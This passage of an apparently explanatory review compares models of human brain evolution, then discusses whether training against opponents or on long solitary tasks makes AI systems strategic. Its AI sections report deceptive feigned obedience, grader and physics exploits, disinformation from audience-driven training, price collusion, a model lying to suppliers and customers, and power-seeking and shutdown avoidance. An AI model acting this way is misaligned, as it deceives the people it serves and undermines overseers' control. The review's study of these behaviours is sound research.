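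| With a partner against another pair | 10% | usually smaller |

González-Forero and Gardner found this mix by holding the energy costs fixed and working through the possible combinations. The best one gave an adult brain of 1.28 kg, compared with 1.31 kg in real women, and also closely matched their body size.

These percentages do not measure how much each kind of challenge enlarged the human brain, because social challenges mostly shrink the brain in this model. Cooperation shrinks it because an animal can rely on its partner's skills and spend less energy on its own. When females face only ecological challenges, their brains grow to the size of a Neanderthal's, which is larger than ours. The best mix includes social challenges partly because they bring the brain down to human size.

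McElreath (2018) explains in *Sizing up human brain evolution* why rivalry fails. A rival can match an animal's gains in skill, whereas an ecological challenge does not evolve. Suppose an animal with skill $s$ gets a share $s/(s+1)$ of the available energy from a fixed obstacle, and $s/(s+r)$ from a contest with a rival of skill $r$. If it doubles its skill from 1 to 2, its share from the obstacle rises from 0.50 to 0.67. If the rival doubles its skill too, the animal's share of the contest stays at 0.50, and both now have a larger brain to feed. Arms races occurred in the model, but brain size cycled or collapsed, with females forgoing growth and reproducing early.

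In Gavrilets and Vose's simulation, by contrast, rivalry drove brain capacity almost to its ceiling. Rivals there competed for mates, and a larger brain reduced survival modestly, regardless of how much food the individual found. In the energy model, the prize must supply the energy the brain uses. Each result follows plausibly from its model's assumptions, and the energy model does not refute the simulation because it contains no males and so no contests over mates. It also leaves out deception and the tracking of relationships, so skill only makes a rival harder to beat.

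The close fit to modern humans is weaker evidence than it looks, because the search adjusted three proportions to match two numbers, adult brain and body size. The model also gets the timing of childhood and adolescence mostly right, but the modellers had chosen five other parameters by hand so that growth roughly followed human data. They then matched other species of *Homo* by changing the mix of challenges and how individuals benefited from learning, again with little independent evidence of how these species spent their time. McElreath adds that some predictions depend on details such as how skill turns into reproductive success, and that the results have no clear meaning for other species.

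The model's support for ecology also depends on a condition that may be social. Human-sized brains evolved in the model only when learning had weakly diminishing returns, so that young females who already knew a lot still gained much from learning more. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture could have this effect, because learners who can draw on a large pool of other people's knowledge do not soon run out of useful things to learn. But the model does not include culture, so this remains a conjecture.

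### Larger brains as a by-product of fertility

The 2018 model assumed that evolution had reached equilibrium, so it could predict the outcome of evolution but not the path to it. In 2024 González-Forero combined it with mathematics that tracks development and evolution together. The combined model started with females whose brains and bodies were the size of those of australopithecines, the small-brained relatives of early humans, and then gave them the human mix of challenges and weakly diminishing returns. Adult brain size then evolved from about 0.6 kg to 1.3 kg.

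The new method also separates the traits that selection acts on directly from those that change because they are linked to them. In the model, every female has the same chance of surviving from one age to the next, and her fertility is proportional to her count of pre-ovulatory follicles, the ones in the ovary that are nearly ready to release an egg. Selection therefore acts directly only on follicles. Brain size at age $a$ changes as

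$$\Delta(\text{brain size at } a) \propto \sum_j L_{aj}\, s_j$$

where $s_j$ is the strength of selection on follicle count at age $j$, and $L_{aj}$ measures how far genes that raise brain size at age $a$ also raise follicle count at age $j$. If every $L_{aj}$ were zero, the brain would not evolve at all. In the simulation, genes for larger brains went with fewer follicles early in life and more follicles later. Females evolved to start reproducing later but with higher fertility, and brains grew along with this change.

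*Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) describes the human brain in the model as a spandrel, a by-product of selection for something else. The brain is still useful in the model because it holds the skills that bring in energy.

If this is right, it is a problem for every hypothesis that treats cognition as the target of selection. The Machiavellian, social brain and ecological accounts all tend to infer from a large brain that selection favoured what the brain does. In the model, a harder ecology and better returns on learning changed how growing a brain early in life affects fertility later, but did not make selection favour intelligence more strongly. The simulated species, from australopithecines to modern humans, all faced the same direct selection and differed only in how their bodies developed.

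However, the modellers built much of this conclusion into their assumptions. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles acknowledge that it follows necessarily from constant survival and from fertility that depends only on follicles. If skilled females were better at escaping leopards, selection would act directly on skill. The label "by-product" also depends on where one draws the line between a trait and its effects. Supporters of the ecological hypothesis thought that memory for fruit trees produced food and that food produced offspring, which is roughly what happens in the model. When González-Forero counted indirect effects as well, selection favoured greater skill throughout, and it favoured larger brains at first and slightly smaller ones by the end. The model therefore leaves the claim that better foragers have more young largely intact. It more strongly challenges the assumption that a difference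 in brain size between two species reflects a difference in how much selection favoured cleverness.

The model also shows that a lineage's history can matter as much as its circumstances. A population whose ancestors developed small bodies lost its brain altogether under the human mix of challenges, but brains expanded under purely ecological challenges even from a poor starting point. Leadbeater and Thornton point out that González-Forero and Gómez-Robles cannot yet explain why fertility and brain size become so tightly linked.

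González-Forero and Gómez-Robles compared the simulated histories with fossils, with mixed results. The path to *Homo sapiens* took about 250 evolutionary steps. If each step lasts 11,500 years, that is 2.9 million years, about the age of the genus *Homo*, but nobody has calibrated the length of a step against data. The simulated Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis*, another large-brained relative, reached full brain size much earlier than the fossils indicate. The brain size of the simulated *Homo habilis*, an early small-brained member of the genus, swung between 400 g and almost 1,000 g before settling at a realistic value. The researchers consider these swings unlikely.

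### The cultural brain model

Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, put learning at the centre of their model. It has three assumptions:

- Larger brains are costly, because they need more energy, take longer to develop and are harder to give birth to.
- Larger brains can store and manage more adaptive knowledge, meaning information that is useful for survival or reproduction.
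- Animals with more adaptive knowledge have more offspring or are less likely to die young.

The knowledge can concern food, predators, tools, rivals or mates, so the model does not specify whether the important problems are social or ecological. It distinguishes between knowledge that animals acquire on their own and knowledge they learn from others.

The simulation starts with 50 groups of ten animals that know nothing and learn only by themselves. Over 200,000 generations, brain size evolves, along with the tendency to copy a parent, the tendency to copy other adults during a longer youth, and the ability to pick out well-informed adults. The risk of dying is

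$$d = \frac{b^2}{10{,}000}\, e^{-\lambda a/b}$$

where $b$ is brain size, $a$ is knowledge, which cannot exceed $b$, and $\lambda$ measures how much knowledge helps survival. An animal with a brain of size 50 and no knowledge has a 25% risk of dying. If it fills its brain and $\lambda$ is 1, the risk falls to 9%. If $\lambda$ is 2, it gets the same protection from a brain only half full. Knowledge also increases an animal's share of the group's births, and groups that know more can grow larger.

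Copying does not easily get started. Suppose an animal with a brain of size 20 can learn 10 units of knowledge alone. If it copies a parent who also knows 10, and 10% is lost in copying, it gets only 9. Copying is better than learning alone if the animal can find someone who knows more, say 13 units, since it then gets 11.7. This is why the ability to choose whom to copy matters so much in the model. Copiers who choose well also pass on improvements that others found by chance.

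Most populations end up in a regime of individual learning, some in a regime of social learning, and a few in one of cumulative culture, where animals rely almost entirely on others and knowledge builds up from generation to generation. In this last regime, more knowledge supports larger groups, larger groups hold more knowledge to copy, and both favour larger brains and a longer youth. Four conditions influence where a population ends up:

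- **Accurate copying.** If too much knowledge is lost in copying, animals do better to learn alone.
- **Capable individual learners.** Somebody has to discover things before others can copy them, so clever ancestors help social learners.
- **A rich environment.** Where a little knowledge brings a lot of food or safety, animals can afford larger brains, and social learners come to rely more on copying.
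- **Moderate competition for offspring.** If the best-informed animals have nearly all the young, brains grow fast at first, but the population loses the variation it needs to move to social learning and often dies out. If knowledge makes no difference to who reproduces, there is too little selection to move it.

The regimes differ in which traits go together across the simulated species, as these correlations show:

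| Traits | Mostly individual learners | Mostly social learners |
|---|---|---|
| Brain size and group size | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| Brain size and amount of social learning | −0.23 | 0.72 |
| Brain size and length of youth | −0.53 | 0.17 |

The model by Muthukrishna and colleagues could explain why group size predicts brain size in primates but not in carnivores or hoofed mammals, which learn less from one another. It also allows for large brains in animals that learn alone, a route that *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* tests. But the model links brain size to group size partly because it assumes that knowledge lets groups grow. If predators set group size in primates, as Dunbar argues, the same correlation could arise in another way. Muthukrishna and colleagues compared their results with real animals only in broad terms, and the correlations depend on the range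 of conditions they chose to simulate.

### The cultural intelligence hypothesis

The model expresses the older cultural intelligence hypothesis mathematically. According to this hypothesis, animals that can learn skills from others gain more from a capable brain, so selection improves their ability to learn, both from others and alone. Species with more opportunities for social learning should therefore become more intelligent. *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals* describes a possible feedback loop in which learned skills in foraging and avoiding predators favour larger brains and a longer youth, which then allow more social learning.

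Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, tested the idea by comparing Sumatran orang-utans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. They used zoo animals living in similar conditions. The Sumatrans were better at solving problems, restrained their impulses more and explored more cautiously. This fits the hypothesis, but the two species provide only one comparison, as do chimpanzees and bonobos.

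The cultural brain model is broader than the hypothesis, because it also covers species whose large brains evolved with little influence from group living. It also does not provide independent evidence that social learning makes animals better at learning alone, because Muthukrishna and colleagues assume that animals with larger brains are always better at learning alone.

### Sterelny on why one lineage took off

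In *Social Intelligence, Human Intelligence and Niche Construction*, Sterelny asks why cognition and cooperation expanded so greatly only in our lineage. He agrees with defenders of the social intelligence hypothesis that changes in the external environment cannot explain this. A less predictable climate, for example, affects many lineages, but the others did not respond as ours did.

The argument shows that external change was not enough, but such change could still have been necessary. It could also have affected one lineage differently because of traits that lineage already had. In González-Forero's simulations, the same conditions produce a human-sized brain from some ancestors but not from others. *Different environmental variables predict body and brain size evolution in Homo* (Will, Krapp and colleagues, 2021) compared fossils from the last million years with reconstructions of past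 climates. Temperature was a major predictor of body size, while other environmental variables predicted brain size. This evidence concerns variation within *Homo*, which had already started on its unusual path, so it leaves Sterelny's question open.

His own answer is that early humans made the environments that selected on them, a process biologists call niche construction. They created a way of getting food that was itself social and that also changed their social lives. The ecological environment still selected on them, but they faced it together, using tools and information, some of it false, from the people around them. A drought, for instance, is less of a threat to a band that knows where to dig for roots.

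If Sterelny is right, the energy model's split of 60% one kind of challenge and 30% another cannot be quite correct, because the same hunt tests knowledge of animals, tools and partners. The energy model also takes the mix of challenges as given, whereas Sterelny argues that people's own behaviour changed it. The cultural brain model does include this kind of feedback, since knowledge changes the size of the group that produces it. But Sterelny's hybrid account is verbal and makes no numerical predictions, so it is harder to prove wrong than either model.

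### What data would tell them apart

The models disagree most clearly about how living with others affects brain size. In the energy model, adults who cooperate evolve smaller brains because they can rely on one another. In the cultural brain model, animals that learn from others evolve larger brains in larger groups because there is more to learn. González-Forero and Gardner cite naked mole-rats, which among mole-rats are the most specialised cooperative breeders and have the smallest relative brain size. But across mammals, species in which others help mothers with their young have larger brains. González-Forero and Gardner answer that this help stops at adulthood, unlike the cooperation in their model. A better test would compare species in which adults share the work of getting food with species in which the young only have many skilled adults to watch.

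Measuring how foraging success rises with skill would test the energy model more directly. If people's returns level off early in training, even where they have a rich culture to learn from, the model cannot predict a human-sized brain. McElreath notes that there are few data on how quickly skills grow with age.

Archaeological dates could also help distinguish the energy model from the cultural account. In the energy model, weakly diminishing returns, and so perhaps cumulative culture, begin after *Homo erectus* and before *Homo heidelbergensis*. Stone tools suggest that cumulative culture arose in the Middle Pleistocene, between about 770,000 and 130,000 years ago, which fits the model. Clear signs of much earlier cumulative culture would count against it. They would fit the cultural account better, since brains had already reached about a kilogram in *Homo erectus*.

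Experiments on living people provide another kind of evidence. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner* uses a resource-sharing game to test what the Machiavellian and cultural hypotheses each imply about human psychology. It treats these as the two main hypotheses under which a runaway process could occur.

González-Forero and Gómez-Robles want researchers to simulate many rival models and keep those that best match the fossils. Because two models can predict the same adult brain, they would also compare how brains and bodies grow from birth, which may distinguish the models. This is feasible because a run that once took three days or more now takes about four minutes. But so far nobody has tested a cultural or Machiavellian model in the same way with the same energy costs, so the energy model has outperformed only other versions of itself.

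## Strategic agency in AI systems trained against other agents

AI researchers can train one program against opponents and a similar program alone. This is close to rerunning the evolution of crows without other crows, which nobody can do. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned more. In self-play, the program's opponents are copies or earlier versions of itself.

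Some researchers expect opponents to make AI systems more strategic as well as more flexible. Strategic agency means pursuing goals over time while allowing for how others will respond, including by influencing what they believe. It comes in degrees, and it has at least four parts:

- planning over a long range, which means acting now for the sake of what becomes possible many steps later;
- modelling others, which means predicting what they will do from what they want, know or have done before;
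- concealment, which covers both hiding information and giving a false impression;
- adapting to being predicted, which means changing course because others have come to expect a certain behaviour.

An ordinary chess engine is strong in planning and weak in the other strategic abilities. It looks many moves ahead and allows for the opponent's best reply at each one. Both players see the whole board, so it has no private information to protect. Its search assumes the opponent will find the best reply, so it gains nothing by setting a trap that only a careless player would fall into. Its strategy is also limited to the board, because its calculations don't cover actions such as distracting or bribing its opponent. A poker program bluffs, so it has some capacity for concealment, but only in poker. How strategic a system is depends on how strong these abilities are and on the range of situations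 in which it can use them.

### Why opponents might make a system strategic

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) starts from the limits of practising alone. If a player places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible, the best solution is to line the edge, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding an opponent who places white stones turns the task into Go, which people have been playing for millennia.

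An autocurriculum is the sequence of problems that learning agents create for one another. When one agent finds a way to win, it changes what its opponent needs to learn, and the opponent's answer sets the first agent a new problem, so nobody has to keep designing harder tasks. Agents that learn together also stay at about the same level. This matters because a beginner who trained only against a grandmaster would lose every game and never receive a reward to learn from. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) argue in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* that an agent alone in a small, unchanging world soon repeats the same actions and stops producing new data, whereas other learning agents keep changing the world it learns from.

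To become strategic, an agent would need opponents that it can beat only by modelling them, as well as new problems. For this part of their argument, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues borrow the Machiavellian account of primate intelligence, in which group members have to keep getting better at predicting one another.

The skills must also carry over to other settings, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in *Multi-agent safety* (2020) that they might. He imagines agents that compete to gather virtual food. Although they are rewarded only for food, they might work out the physics of their simulated world, invent ways to communicate or form coalitions to get more of it. He compares this to human evolution, which over a very long time gave people general abilities that now let them learn, in only a few years, to do jobs that evolution never selected for.

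Ngo expects motives to carry over too. Suppose an agent came to want resources for their own sake because gathering them was useful throughout its long training. Its developers then briefly train it to run a company without hoarding anything for itself. The agent could lose its old goal, or it could work out that the best way to pursue that goal is to feign obedience until it has more power. Ngo thinks the second outcome is more likely because it takes only one extra inference, while the first requires removing a goal that training has reinforced many times. Such an agent would be planning far ahead, modelling the people in charge of it and concealing its aims from them.

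This is a conjecture about systems that nobody had built, and it depends on an agent spending most of its training competing with others. Ngo also says that a complex environment could similarly challenge a single agent. If so, other agents are only one source of enough difficult problems.

### Cycles, safe strategies and skills that stay in the game

Leibo and colleagues point out that an autocurriculum can cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays rock loses to a version that plays paper, which loses to one that plays scissors, which loses to one that plays rock. Each version always beats the one before it, which looks like steady progress, but the fourth version is identical to the first.

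Training against many older versions as well as the latest prevents the loop. But in a game this small, the agent's play then drifts towards choosing each move a third of the time. No opponent can exploit that, so there is nothing left to learn. Learning continues for longer in larger games. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by self-play, rediscovered several patterns known to human experts and later dropped some of them in favour of new variations. Even so, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues think arms races alone produce limited innovation. They argue that in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the range of strategies narrows as players improve, until only a few remain, each of which beats some of the others and loses to the rest. One remedy is to vary the opponents. AlphaStar, which reached the level of champions at the video game StarCraft II, trained against separate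 pools of opponents, each of which forced it to learn particular strategies.

Rock-paper-scissors also suggests that competing well may not require modelling the opponent. A player who chooses each move at random with equal probability breaks even on average against anybody, without knowing anything about them. Every finite two-player zero-sum game has a strategy that guarantees a certain average result whatever the other side does, and good self-play tends to move towards it. Self-play may therefore teach an agent to be hard to exploit without teaching it to understand anyone. With more players, or with interests that partly overlap, such strategies no longer guarantee a good result, and knowing who will side with whom becomes important. This gives some support to Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues' view that innovation can keep building on itself only outside two-player zero-sum games.

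Ngo (2020), in *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, notes that chess, Go and StarCraft demand advanced skills, but the AI systems that became champions at them did not become generally intelligent. He concludes that environments in which general intelligence readily develops are probably rare. There is some evidence of more modest transfer between tasks. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, trained simulated bodies to compete in simple physical games. Kickers learned feints that fooled a defender, and humanoid figures trained to wrestle coped with a simulated wind that was absent from their training. However, staying upright in a wind is similar to staying upright in a wrestling match, and nobody tested whether the kickers could mislead opponents in a different game.

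### Hide-and-seek

The best-known demonstration of an autocurriculum came from OpenAI. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, put teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps, which agents could move and lock in place. Hiders each received +1 at every step when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker saw any of them, and seekers received the reverse. For the first 40% of each game the seekers could not move and nobody earned anything. The researchers gave no reward for touching objects. Six strategies appeared in turn:

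| New strategy | Games played by then |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | from the start |
| Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them | about 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters | about 100 million |
| Hiders lock the ramps far from the shelter | about 110 million |
| Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter | about 380 million |
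| Hiders lock every box before building | later still |

The researchers had expected the fourth strategy to be the last. Agents could ride a box only because a quirk in the simulation let them push themselves along while standing on something they were holding. Other agents exploited errors in the simulated physics, much as some models exploit the programs that grade them.

The hiders clearly planned, since they spent the unrewarded opening of each game preparing for the rest of it. It is less clear whether they modelled other agents. A locked ramp is useful against any seeker that might use it, so a hider can learn to lock ramps without predicting what a particular seeker will do. The hiders were rewarded for staying out of sight, and they did not learn to plant false beliefs. The adaptation in the table also happened over many millions of games, as training altered the agents' neural network.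 This resembles natural selection on a lineage more than it resembles an individual noticing that a rival has seen through its habits.

In the experiment, the same network controlled hiders and seekers, so whatever it learned in one role was available in the other. This bears on why arms races between similar animals, such as jays that both hide and steal food, might favour general abilities. When agents had separate networks, all six strategies still appeared, but training took more games.

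The arms race also depended on the physical setting. When the researchers reduced the random variation between games, fewer stages appeared, and hiders sometimes ran away and used boxes as movable shields. That variation is closer to ecological than to social complexity. Competition pushed the agents to find new strategies, but they needed a varied environment to do so. Baker and colleagues also say that the game probably has no further stages.

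The researchers compared these agents with others that had no opponents and were instead given a form of curiosity, a reward for reaching situations they had rarely met. The curious agents moved boxes and travelled a good deal when the program counted only the boxes' positions as part of the situation. When it counted everything the agents could observe, they moved boxes much less, because so many unfamiliar situations had nothing to do with boxes. To make curiosity lead to useful behaviour, the researchers would have had to decide in advance which features were interesting, whereas competition directed the agents to useful ones. But the comparison covers only one kind of solitary training, and does not show how agents would have done if they had been rewarded alone for a series of hard building tasks.

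Finally, they tested whether earlier training in hide-and-seek helped agents learn five other tasks in the same simulated world:

| Task | Agents trained on hide-and-seek |
|---|---|
| Lock a box and return to the starting point | slightly better than curious agents and agents trained from scratch |
| Lock four boxes in an order the agent must discover | slightly better than both |
| Put boxes on marked sites | slightly better than both |
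| Keep count of boxes that have gone out of sight | slightly worse than curious agents |
| Build a shelter around an object | no better in the end than agents trained from scratch, and slightly slower to learn |

Hiders had built shelters in hundreds of millions of games, but this gave them no advantage when they had to build one for another purpose. Baker and colleagues suspect that the network's skills were too entangled to separate and reuse. None of the five tasks involved another agent, so they did not test whether planning against rivals carried over.

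### Language models that train against themselves

Agents in these simulated worlds start with no knowledge, whereas a language model starts from a vast amount of human writing, including stories about liars, advice on negotiation and records of games. Its strategic behaviour may therefore come from training against other agents, from an instruction in its prompt, or from what it had already learned, and each source would support a different conclusion about social training.

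In 2025, Bo Liu, Leon Guertler and colleagues introduced SPIRAL, a method that trains a language model by having it play two-player zero-sum games against itself. Their main model was small and had not yet been trained in reasoning. After they trained it on Kuhn poker, a game with only three cards, its scores rose by roughly 8 or 9% on mathematics tests and by a similar amount on tests of general reasoning, though neither subject was part of the training. A model that was already good at reasoning gained about 2% on average.

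Kuhn poker rewards bluffing, but it needs little understanding of an opponent. Each player puts one chip in the pot and gets a jack, queen or king, and one may then bet another chip. Suppose a player always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack a third of the time. An opponent with the queen who sees a bet knows that it comes from a jack one time in four. Calling the bet risks 1 chip to win 3, so on average calling earns

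$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times 3 - \tfrac{3}{4} \times 1 = 0$$

and the opponent does equally well by calling or by giving up. The bluffer can follow this rule without any view of what the other player believes.

SPIRAL traces the gains to three habits the games encouraged, all of which would help with mathematics: breaking a problem into parts, calculating expected values and working through cases one by one. This is good evidence that skills learned against an opponent can carry over to other settings, which hide-and-seek showed only weakly. But the skill that carried over was careful reasoning, and the tests didn't measure whether the model became more inclined to conceal or manipulate outside the games.

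Another 2025 experiment is closer to an epistemic arms race. Mickel Liu and colleagues had one model alternate between an attacker, which wrote requests designed to get a harmful answer, and a defender, which tried to answer safely. Attackers trained against an improving defender found more varied attacks than those trained against a fixed one. Defenders trained against improving attackers also resisted attacks much better on a standard test than those trained against fixed attackers. This supports the claim that adapting opponents supply new problems for longer than static ones do. The attacks became more varied still when the model could plan out of its opponent's sight. In this case training did strengthen a strategic skill, getting past another agent's defences, although the researchers had set up the contest to do that.

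### Competing for an audience

Batu El and James Zou studied a different kind of competition in 2025. Their language models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, and other language models played the audience and chose between competing versions. El and Zou then trained the writers on the messages that won. These were the gains they highlighted, along with the rise in undesirable content that accompanied them:

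| Setting | Gain with the audience | Rise in undesirable content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% larger vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The models behaved this way even when instructed to stay truthful, so the prompt didn't cause it. Training made the behaviour more common, but the models could already mislead before it, because training on winning messages can only reinforce what a model sometimes writes already. The percentages are relative increases, so even after the largest one, the behaviour could appear in only a small share of posts.

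The experiment is more informative about judges that can be fooled than about arms races. The audience never learned to spot false claims, so no arms race between deception and detection could begin. Each writer had to learn what the audience liked, but did not have to outwit its rival. A model trained to please the same audience without a competitor might well have learned the same tricks. The rivalry mainly determined which messages counted as successes.

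### Social deduction games and simulated markets

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) report in *AI Agent Behavioral Science* that language models deceive, persuade and form alliances when playing Werewolf and Avalon, games in which a few players have secret roles that the rest try to discover. They describe these behaviours as emerging through interaction, since nobody programs them in. That is true of the particular lies, but the rules of Werewolf require the werewolves to hide their identity, and the models' training data presumably included many accounts of people playing it. The prompt therefore elicits a capacity the models already had, and the games do not show that playing against others created it.

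Satvik Golechha and Adrià Garriga-Alonso had 18 language models play a text version of *Among Us*, in which impostors kill the other players while pretending to be one of them. They reported in 2025 that models trained with reinforcement learning were much better at deceiving than at detecting deception. Developers had mostly used reinforcement learning on problems a model solves alone, such as mathematics and programming, so social training probably doesn't explain this gap. The models also differed in size, age and many other ways, any of which could have contributed.

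Earlier pricing experiments allow a cleaner comparison between strategies learned by training against other agents and strategies a model already has. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs started with no knowledge and could not communicate, but they still learned to charge more than competitive prices. Training against another learner taught them to sustain those prices by punishing a rival that cut its price and then gradually returning to high prices. When Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer put language models in a similar position, the models reached high prices quickly, without any training for the task. Small changes to seemingly harmless phrases in the prompt substantially altered how high the prices went. The models' text about their decisions suggested that they kept prices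 high to avoid a price war, an idea they could have learned from economics textbooks.

Newer models show more elaborate behaviour. In February 2026 Andon Labs, which tests AI systems by letting them run businesses, reported how Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's latest model, ran a simulated vending machine. It was told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. When it had competitors, it persuaded them to charge the same prices. It also lied to suppliers and told a customer that a refund was coming, then decided not to pay. Its behaviour combined planning, modelling others and concealment in one long task. The instruction encouraged ruthlessness, but the model worked out the methods itself. Outsiders cannot tell what in its training taught it to do so.

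Strategy can also come from a separate program that chooses the prompts. In *ALSO*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) left a language model unchanged and gave it a new instruction at each turn of a conversation, such as to cooperate, bargain firmly or withhold information. A small program learned which instructions were working and made them more likely. It still chose partly at random, because a partner could learn to exploit a fixed approach. Overall scores on a test of social skill improved by 16.6%, with the largest gain, 84%, in how well the relationship turned out, as judged by another language model. The system adapts to being predicted, but only through the small program, so the language model alone would be no more strategic than before.

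### Training agents to cooperate

Cooperation can also create an endless series of new problems. Leibo and colleagues describe a cooperative autocurriculum that starts with a shared resource, such as a fishery. Each user gains by taking more, so the group needs rules and somebody to punish those who break them. But punishing takes effort, and everyone would rather leave it to others, so the group has a new problem to solve. In a 2018 simulation by Hughes and colleagues, some agents learned to punish those who took too much. An agent that shares a resource has to plan and anticipate others, and may benefit from concealing its own overuse, so this training could promote every part of strategic agency. It could do so because the agents' interests still partly conflict, as in the simulated games where cooperators needed intelligence to avoid being cheated.

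When interests align more closely, cooperation may need very little strategy. In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) gave each of 64 agents six artificial genes and added to its reward a share of its partner's reward, in proportion to the genes they had in common. If helping takes 1 from the giver's own reward and adds 3 to the receiver's, the giver gains overall when the two share more than a third of their genes. The agents learned to follow this kind of rule, though each one just looked up its partner in a table of learned values and considered only the immediate reward. Rosseau and colleagues expect an arms race of strategies in richer worlds with changing populations, but have not yet tested this.

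*An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (Ye, Tao and Jaques, 2025) compared incentives for four agents in a game resembling *Minecraft*, where they earned points for 22 achievements such as collecting coal or placing a furnace. Agents achieved less when they were also rewarded for attacking others and penalized for being attacked than when each pursued only its own points. They also achieved less when all four shared one reward, probably because a shared reward makes it hard to tell whose action earned it. These results count against a simple link between social pressure and skill. However, the agents trained for 100 million steps, while the hide-and-seek agents needed about 32 billion to reach their fourth strategy, so an arms race might not have had time to develop.

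Ye and colleagues also found no benefit from watching an expert. Agents that could see an expert averaged 14.4 achievements, and agents that could not averaged 15.4. But the expert averaged only 15.8, little better than the agents without one, so the test could hardly have detected social learning. The agents did help one another by accident. When they needed a crafting table, they used one they had built themselves less than 10% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen at random among the four agents' tables.

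Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues report that current methods for training agents to cooperate tend to be brittle and to generalise poorly to new situations. They also argue that intelligent members of a tightly cooperative group are more useful to it but harder to control, and that in nature members often become simpler as the group becomes more unified, as in ant colonies. If AI systems followed this pattern, close cooperation might make a group more capable while its members became less strategic.

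Some AI safety researchers have nevertheless hoped to use social training to produce trustworthy systems. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) includes the idea of training agents in an environment that rewards cooperation, honesty and willingness to accept correction, imitating the forces that made humans cooperative. Ngo suggests adding human instructions to a competitive world, with large rewards for obeying them even when they conflict with what the agent already wants. This proposal is part of his series *Shaping safer goals*, whose techniques he describes as speculative brainstorming. A reader objected that an agent that already wanted to survive and gather resources might obey only to serve those ends. Ngo accepted the concern but hoped it would be less serious if obedience training began early, perhaps a fifth of the way through training instead of at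 the very end.

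## Strategic agency in AI systems trained on solitary tasks

Developers train language models largely on tasks without an opponent, such as proving a theorem or repairing a program, and reward them for succeeding. Some researchers argue that such tasks are enough to make a system strategic if they are long and difficult, because an agent needs many of the same abilities to get past obstacles as to get past opponents. If only rivals could make a system strategic, this training should instead produce good problem-solvers that seldom plan around anyone else.

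### Persistence over a long task

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls a task long-horizon when its outcome depends on keeping track of earlier events, respecting dependencies, or recovering from mistakes, so a task with many steps does not necessarily qualify. Step counts are misleading partly because an agent that keeps failing can take eighty operations on a task that needs only twenty.

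Correcting mistakes matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 2% of steps, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result. If it corrects none of them, it completes a 50-step task 36% of the time. If it corrects three out of four, it succeeds 78% of the time. Over 200 steps, the success rates are 2% and 37%. Rewarding success on long tasks therefore favours agents that check their progress and find another way when blocked. Anyone who watched such an agent get past several obstacles to the same result would naturally say that it wanted that result. Some AI safety researchers conclude that skill at long tasks and goal-directed behaviour are nearly the same thing. They fear that such an agent would treat a person trying to switch it off as another obstacle.

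Critics reply that a system can be good at working out how to reach a goal without having that goal, and that given a different request, it would work out how to reach something else. Some of the persistence may also come from the harness, the software that runs the model's tools and manages what it remembers. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, finds that the length of task an agent can complete often depends less on the model than on the harness, and that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better one. A model and its harness together can still pursue a goal stubbornly, so the worry remains, but success on long tasks is weak evidence that training has given the model lasting goals of its own.

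*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* tests whether simple abilities such as persistence and adaptability predict success on harder work. Scores on a simple adaptability test correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software. This doesn't show that adaptability makes the long tasks possible, because better models tend to do better at everything, much as larger primates have larger brains and may also live in larger groups.

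### Securing useful means

Planning also helps when resources are scarce. Money, computing time, information and access are useful for almost any task, so an agent may gain by securing them before it needs them. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same useful means.

Alexander Turner, a different Turner from the one behind the jellyfish model, helped to give this idea a mathematical form. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied a single agent that moves between states of a simple world, each with its own reward. No other agent acts in it. They defined the power of a state as roughly the best average reward an agent could get from there on, averaged over many possible reward functions. In their example, the agent can shut down for good or move into one of two rooms. If rewards are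 random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent cares about the distant future, power works out like this:

| Where the agent is | What it can do next | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | Stay there | 0.50 |
| Left room | Stay in one state, or alternate between two | 0.58 |
| Right room | Stay in whichever of two states is better | 0.67 |

Having options is useful to an agent even before it knows what it will want. For example, a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 averages 0.50, while the larger of two such numbers averages 0.67. Alexander Turner and his colleagues proved that in many environments, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions, and this usually means avoiding shutdown. They limited the claim to agents that act optimally and left its extension to learning systems for later work.

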